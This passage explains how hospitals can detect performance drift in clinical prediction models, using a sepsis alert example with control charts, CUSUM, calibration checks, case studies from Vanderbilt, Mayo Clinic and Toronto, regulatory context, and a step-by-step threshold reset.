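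Reducing false alarms always delays the detection of some shifts. Suppose the example hospital widened the limits on all 60 charts so that together they raised one false alarm about every 31 years, as a single chart does now. The upper limit for the alert rate would rise from 16.5% to 17.4%. The charts would still detect the flu wave in its first month, but the chance of detecting the 0.2-standard-deviation rise in scores in a given month would fall from 98% to 88%, and the halved base rate would go undetected for decades.

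## Detecting performance loss from outcomes, and resetting the threshold

Tests that use no outcomes can't detect a pure concept shift, and the shifts they do detect may be harmless. Outcomes arrive later, but they show whether the alerts still find patients with sepsis and help a hospital decide what to change.

### One month of reviewed alerts

Suppose the example hospital's base rate halves to 2%. In the first month the software flags 216 admissions, staff review every chart, and they find that 20 of these patients had sepsis. The PPV is 9.3%, although the log predicted 17.2%. If nothing had changed, the standard error of a PPV based on 216 alerts would be

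$$\sqrt{\frac{0.172 \times 0.828}{216}} \approx 0.026$$

so the result is about three standard errors below expectation. A control chart with limits at three standard errors has roughly a 55% chance of signaling in any such month, so on average it would signal within two months. The chart of the alert rate would take three years.

The chart's sensitivity falls quickly as staff review fewer alerts. If they review only a random half, the chance of a signal each month drops to about 12%.

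PPV also doesn't measure missed cases, and it rises if all scores fall and the alerts catch fewer cases. The hospital should therefore investigate a rise in PPV as well as a fall, and estimate the number of missed cases by reviewing a random sample of patients who scored below the threshold.

PPV can change because a model is applied to different patients. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Davis and colleagues followed a model that predicts whether a patient will have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide within 30 days. They tracked the number needed to screen, which is 1 divided by the PPV. Its monthly median was 19 in the first year and 136 from February 2021 on, after the medical center started applying the model to a much broader group of patients. The PPV had dropped from about 5% to 0.7%. Among the original group, the number needed to screen was only 22. Retraining the model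 in response to the drop would have addressed the wrong problem, which the team could see only because it calculated the number for the original group separately.

### Counting alerts one at a time

A hospital doesn't have to wait for the end of the month. It can update a CUSUM chart after each reviewed alert, using a score that compares two explanations: the PPV is still 17.2%, or it has fallen to 9.3%. Each true alert changes the sum by

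$$\ln\frac{0.0926}{0.1724} \approx -0.62$$

and each false alert by

$$\ln\frac{0.9074}{0.8276} \approx +0.09$$

As before, the hospital resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative and investigates when it exceeds a limit, such as 6. By a standard approximation, this chart would detect the halved base rate after about 200 alerts, or four weeks, and raise a false alarm once every five or six years.

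Without the reset at zero, this is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It suits a question with a fixed starting date, such as whether a new software version has lowered the PPV. The hospital could stop the test once the data are 20 times as likely under the lower PPV as under the old one, which would take about 115 alerts if the PPV had halved. As with the bets described earlier, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5% if the PPV is still 17.2%.

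The test is a poor choice for open-ended monitoring because its sum would fall to about −86 during a good year, and after a later shift it would take more than a year just to return to zero.

The hospital also has to decide how low the PPV must fall to matter. With the numbers above, the sum tends to rise only if fewer than about 13% of alerts are true. A fall from 17.2% to 14.6%, which can happen when all scores rise by a fifth of a standard deviation, would rarely trigger a signal. The hospital may want this. Davis and colleagues warn that drift detectors can find statistically significant changes that make no clinical difference, and that staff may then question the point of pausing or updating a model.

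### The delay before outcomes are known

Sepsis usually becomes apparent during the hospital stay, but confirming it through coding and chart review can take weeks. For an outcome like suicide attempts within 30 days, the delay is at least a month. If the example hospital's reviews arrive four weeks late, the CUSUM chart will signal about eight weeks after the base rate halves, and staff will have received about 400 alerts in the meantime.

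Delays in confirming alerts can also bias the result. In a normal month, 40 of 232 alerts are true. If a quarter of the true ones still await confirmation and the hospital counts them as false, the PPV appears as 13% instead of 17%. The latest month will then always look worse than the months before it. The hospital can avoid this by giving every alert the same follow-up time and leaving out alerts that haven't reached it.

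Staff may notice a problem before it shows up on a chart. Davis and colleagues recommend that the people who run a model have a regular way to hear from its users, who may also find it unhelpful even when its measured performance hasn't changed.

### Calibration over time

If a model produces risks instead of arbitrary scores, a hospital can compare the number of cases with the number the model predicted:

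$$\text{O:E} = \frac{\text{observed cases}}{\text{sum of the predicted risks}}$$

Suppose the example hospital's score is a calibrated risk. In a normal month, the predicted risks add up to 67 and 67 patients develop sepsis, so the ratio of observed to predicted cases is 1. After the base rate halves, there are 33 cases, but the sum of predicted risks falls only to about 62. The ratio is then 0.53, nearly four standard errors below 1. This measure uses more information than PPV because it counts every patient, but it requires an outcome for every patient.

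A ratio of 1 can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the model predicts 30 cases among 1,500 low-risk patients and 37 among 167 high-risk patients, and the hospital observes 40 and 27. Both totals are 67, but only 16% of the high-risk patients developed sepsis, compared with the predicted 22%. Davis and colleagues note that drift is most harmful near the risk at which staff act, so a hospital should check calibration separately near that risk, even though it will have fewer cases there.

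Davis and others documented this kind of drift in 2017 for models of acute kidney injury, and in 2020 they published a way to detect it and use the result to decide when to update a model. Some drift detectors also indicate which data to use for the update. Adaptive windowing, which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007, keeps a window of recent results and repeatedly splits it into an older and a newer part. If the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part, leaving data mostly from after the change.

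### Two years of monitoring at Mayo Clinic

A hospital may not have enough staff time to collect outcomes. Faust, Wilson and colleagues, in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, describe how a team at Mayo Clinic in Minnesota monitored a model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. The team had planned to collect outcomes, which required a separate data pipeline. As its other work increased, the team dropped the pipeline and monitored the predicted risks instead.

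The resulting platform compares the model's predictions and each of its 126 inputs from the past two weeks with the training data. It also shows missing values and the number of predictions per day, since a day with none means something has broken. Four people took month-long turns checking it every Monday and Thursday, which usually took five to ten minutes.

Most of the errors they found were technical, such as a database being unavailable during its nightly update, a certificate expiring, or a software upgrade breaking the model's connection to the patient record. In one case, troponin tests seemed to become gradually rarer because the laboratory had adopted a new code for the test. The team fixed this by linking the new code to the old input. If the model had retrained itself automatically, it might have learned a false connection between missing troponin values and the need for palliative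 care.

The team used a color code to tell clinicians about problems. Yellow meant that scores might be out of date and staff should use their own judgment, and red meant that staff should not use the tool until the team had fixed it.

Faust and colleagues report that the average predicted risk rose by 0.005% per day, which they call functionally small. If they mean percentage points, the rise adds up to about 3.7 points over two years, which would almost double the average risk of 4% at the example hospital. Without outcomes, the team could not tell whether such a rise occurred because patients were sicker or because the model had begun to overestimate their risk.

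### Matching the response to the shift

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) suggests deciding how strongly to respond to a shift by its speed, size, cause and impact. The paper comes from an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines and devices regulator. A sudden, large shift in a tool for diagnosis or triage may justify suspending the tool, investigating urgently and notifying the authorities. For a slow, small shift in a screening tool, closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough. The paper recommends setting a warning level and an action level in advance but leaves the numbers to be chosen case by case.

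| Response | Suits | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the data feed | A changed code, a missing input, a new analyzer | Doesn't help if the patients have changed |
| Pause the alerts | A sudden, large failure with an unknown cause | Staff lose the true alerts too |
| Move the threshold | Scores that have all shifted alike, a new base rate, fewer staff | Doesn't improve how the score ranks patients |
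| Recalibrate the risks | Label shift, or risks that are too high or too low by a consistent amount | Usually doesn't improve the ranking either |
| Reweight old records and refit | Covariate shift with few new outcomes | Assumes an unchanged risk for given features |
| Retrain on new records | Concept shift with many new outcomes | Needs many cases, and alerts may have altered the outcomes |

Pausing the alerts has a downside even if they perform badly. In the flu wave, the example hospital's nurses would get about 380 alerts a month, and only 20 would be true. But a pause would leave those 20 patients without an alert.

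Resetting the threshold can fully correct for some equipment changes. Rotalinti and colleagues describe an AI system for breast screening that recalled three times as many women after a software update to the mammography machine, although the AI hadn't changed. The remedy was a separate threshold for each version of the machine's software.

Recalibrating often has the same effect on alerts as moving the threshold, as in the correction for a new base rate. Unlike moving the threshold, it also corrects any risk estimate shown to staff.

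To reweight old records, Elayan and colleagues fit a model that predicts whether a record comes from the old or the new period. This gives each old record a weight based on how much more or less common similar patients have become. The researchers capped the weights at 1 so that no old record could count as more than one patient. The weights don't correct for a new event rate, so the researchers also added a term to the prediction model that let the overall risk differ between periods.

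Retraining is the most thorough response but not always the best. According to Davis and colleagues, retraining on recent patients discards what the existing model has learned, can fit chance patterns in a small sample, and may do no better than recalibration. Some vendors' licenses also forbid customers to recalibrate or retrain a model. A hospital with such a license can still change the threshold or pause the alerts.

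### What reweighting can and cannot repair

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested these responses on a related problem. It studies software that acts only when a prediction seems reliable enough and otherwise leaves the decision to someone else. Before using the software, the developer wants statistical proof, called a certificate, that at least 90% of the predictions it acts on are correct. This share, the precision, corresponds to an alert's PPV.

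Certifying that an error rate is below a limit takes more data the closer the true rate is to that limit. With fifty groups of predictions and a 10% limit, each group needs 450 checked predictions for an 80% chance of a certificate if its true error rate is 5%, but 13,407 if it is 9%. Likewise, if the example hospital's true PPV is 17.2%, it would need to review roughly 130 alerts for an 80% chance of showing that its PPV is at least 10%, and about 1,600 (seven months of alerts) for the same chance of showing that it is at least 15%.

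Priye and colleagues changed the data after certification. The task was to classify requests to a virtual assistant, some of which fit none of the software's categories. In one test, they raised the share of such requests to 30%, which is a label shift. In another, they left the requests unchanged but turned some confident, correct predictions into errors, which is a concept shift.

| Change and response | Precision | Share of requests it acts on |
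|---|---|---|
| Label shift, old threshold | 75.3% | – |
| Label shift, reweighted with the true new shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Label shift, reweighted with estimated shares | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Concept shift at 5% severity, new outcomes | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Concept shift at 10% severity, new outcomes | No certificate | 0% |

Reweighting corrected for the label shift, but the software then acted on fewer than half of the requests. With estimated shares, it acted on more of them but missed the 90% target. Reweighting could not help with the concept shift, because every record gets a weight of 1 if the features are as common as before. Using new outcomes restored the precision at 5% severity, but only by roughly halving the share of requests the software acted on.

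Monitoring was too slow to protect the requests that came before a repair. At 2.5% severity, the monitor detected the shift only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes. The percentages come from text requests and artificial errors, so they don't predict what would happen to sepsis alerts. But the limit on reweighting applies to patients too, because it follows from how reweighting works.

### When to retrain: the Toronto results

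The Toronto study by Subasri and colleagues, which used a label-free detector, also tested when to update the model by simulating daily use from March 2019 to August 2020. Updates prompted by a detected shift worked better than updates at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. The best results came from updating every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data, with a p-value below 0.01 as the signal for a shift. Training for too long at each update made the model worse, partly because it lost what it had learned from earlier patients.

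These settings may not suit other hospitals. The simulation covered only 18 months, enough for four updates at 120-day intervals, and included the first wave of COVID-19. Subasri and colleagues say that others would have to tune such settings again. At the example hospital, 60 days of data would contain about 130 sepsis cases, which is enough to correct the overall level of risk but very few for retraining a model with dozens of inputs.

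The paper reports that updating the model raised its AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it alone. This figure is implausible because the old model's AUROC would have been only 0.56, barely better than chance, even if the updated model had ranked patients perfectly. The model's AUROC for the main groups of diagnoses was between 0.75 and 0.87, and the overall gain from training on all seven hospitals was only 0.04. The study supports the claim that updating helped, but it gives no usable estimate of how much.

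Smaller hospitals could retrain on pooled records, but the Toronto results show that more data can make a model worse. Community hospitals gained the most from a model trained only on community hospital data. Adding more community data made the model steadily worse at academic hospitals.

### What hospitals do and what regulators expect

In 2025, 70% of US hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' health trajectories or risks (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 74% got at least some of it from the vendor of their record system. Many hospitals therefore depend on a vendor to change anything except the threshold.

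Estimates of how many hospitals check their predictive models differ. In *Health Affairs* in January 2025, Nong and colleagues analyzed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. They found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. ASTP used the same survey and put the share that evaluated accuracy at 80%. The two analyses may have handled missing or unclear answers differently.

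ASTP reports that in 2024, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated or monitored it after launch, but only 58% did so for most or all of their models. A further 18% didn't know. The survey doesn't show whether hospitals looked at outcomes. A team like the one at Mayo Clinic could truthfully report monitoring its model, even though it could not have calculated a PPV.

US guidance on model changes is mainly for manufacturers. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer can describe in advance which changes it plans to make and how it will test them. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer then doesn't need a new application for each change the plan covers. The guidance is not binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens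 quotes the FDA's statement that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

A vendor's planned update can catch a hospital unprepared by changing what a score of 25 means, so hospitals should ask vendors to announce updates in advance. Davis and colleagues describe a good example, a national surgical risk calculator whose owners update it twice a year and tell users about recent changes in an on-screen banner.

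Rotalinti and colleagues expect AI medical devices to count as high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, which places duties on the organizations that use such systems, including hospitals, as well as on their makers. They say the manufacturer still has the main responsibility for managing drift. They also treat a change of threshold as a form of drift, because it can strongly affect safety. A hospital should test a new threshold as carefully as it would a new model, even though changing the threshold isn't a distribution shift.

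### Resetting the example hospital's threshold

Suppose two months have passed since the base rate halved, and the PPV chart has signaled. Staff have reviewed all 432 alerts and found that 40 were true. From a random sample of scores below the threshold, they estimate that another 27 cases had no alert. The hospital could proceed as follows.

1. **Check the records.** The hospital confirms that all outcomes are in, that reviewers used the same definition of sepsis as before, and that nobody has updated the software or changed a laboratory code. These checks take little time, and a fault here would make the remaining steps pointless.

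2. **Decide whether to pause.** The alerts still find 20 patients with sepsis a month, and the number of alerts is normal. The hospital leaves them on and tells staff that more of them are false than usual.

3. **Find out what changed.** Several changes could have halved the number of true alerts, but they would have affected the other counts differently:

| Over two months | Alerts | True alerts | Missed cases |
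|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 464 | 80 | 53 |
| Base rate halves | 432 | 40 | 27 |
| Flu wave | 759 | 40 | 27 |
| Treatment after alerts prevents half of the flagged cases | 464 | 40 | 53 |

The hospital's counts match a halved base rate. The missed cases matter most because they rule out that the alerts look worse only because treatment works. Sensitivity is 40 of 67, or 60%, as before. With only 67 cases, its margin of error is at least 12 points, so the hospital also checks that patients with sepsis score about the same as in the old log.

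4. **Apply the original rule.** Suppose the hospital had chosen its threshold because it would accept 12 or 13 false alerts for one more true one. In the bell-curve model, this corresponds to a risk of 7.4% for patients right at the threshold. Their risk is now 3.8%, or about 25 false alerts for each true one. Raising the threshold by half a standard deviation brings the risk at the threshold back to 7.4%. Other rules would lead to other choices:

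| Aim | Alerts in six months | Cases caught, of 200 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 60% sensitivity (old threshold) | 1,296 | 120 | 9.3% |
| Keep the alert rate at 13.9% | 1,392 | 124 | 8.9% |
| Keep the risk at the threshold at 7.4% | 541 | 81 | 14.9% |
| Keep the PPV at 17.2% | 402 | 69 | 17.2% |

The hospital should not pick the row it likes best after seeing the table. If it wants a different balance between false alerts and missed cases, it should agree on one with its clinicians before looking at the table.

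5. **Allow for chance.** With 67 cases among 3,333 admissions, the true base rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 2.5%. The right increase is then between about a third and seven-tenths of a standard deviation. A cautious hospital could raise the threshold by a third now and go further if the next two months confirm the lower base rate.

6. **Test the new threshold before using it.** For one more month, the hospital keeps the old threshold live and records which patients the higher one would have flagged. Staff already investigate all of these patients, so their outcomes will be known. If the hospital tests the full increase of half a standard deviation, it should expect about 90 alerts, 13 of them true. An alert rate outside 3.7% to 7.1% would mean that something else has changed.

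7. **Restart the monitoring with new limits.** After the switch, there are only 90 alerts a month to review, and the standard error of the monthly PPV grows from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, so the chart will take longer to detect a problem. The hospital also continues to review a random sample of the 126 patients a month whose scores fall between the new threshold and the old one. Otherwise it would lose the outcomes it needs to judge whether to lower the threshold again.

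8. **Set a condition for going back.** If the base rate returns to 4%, the higher threshold will miss 239 of 400 cases in six months instead of 160. The PPV will meanwhile rise to 26%, which could look like an improvement. The hospital therefore writes down in advance that such a rise, or a base rate above 3% for two months, will prompt a new review of the threshold.
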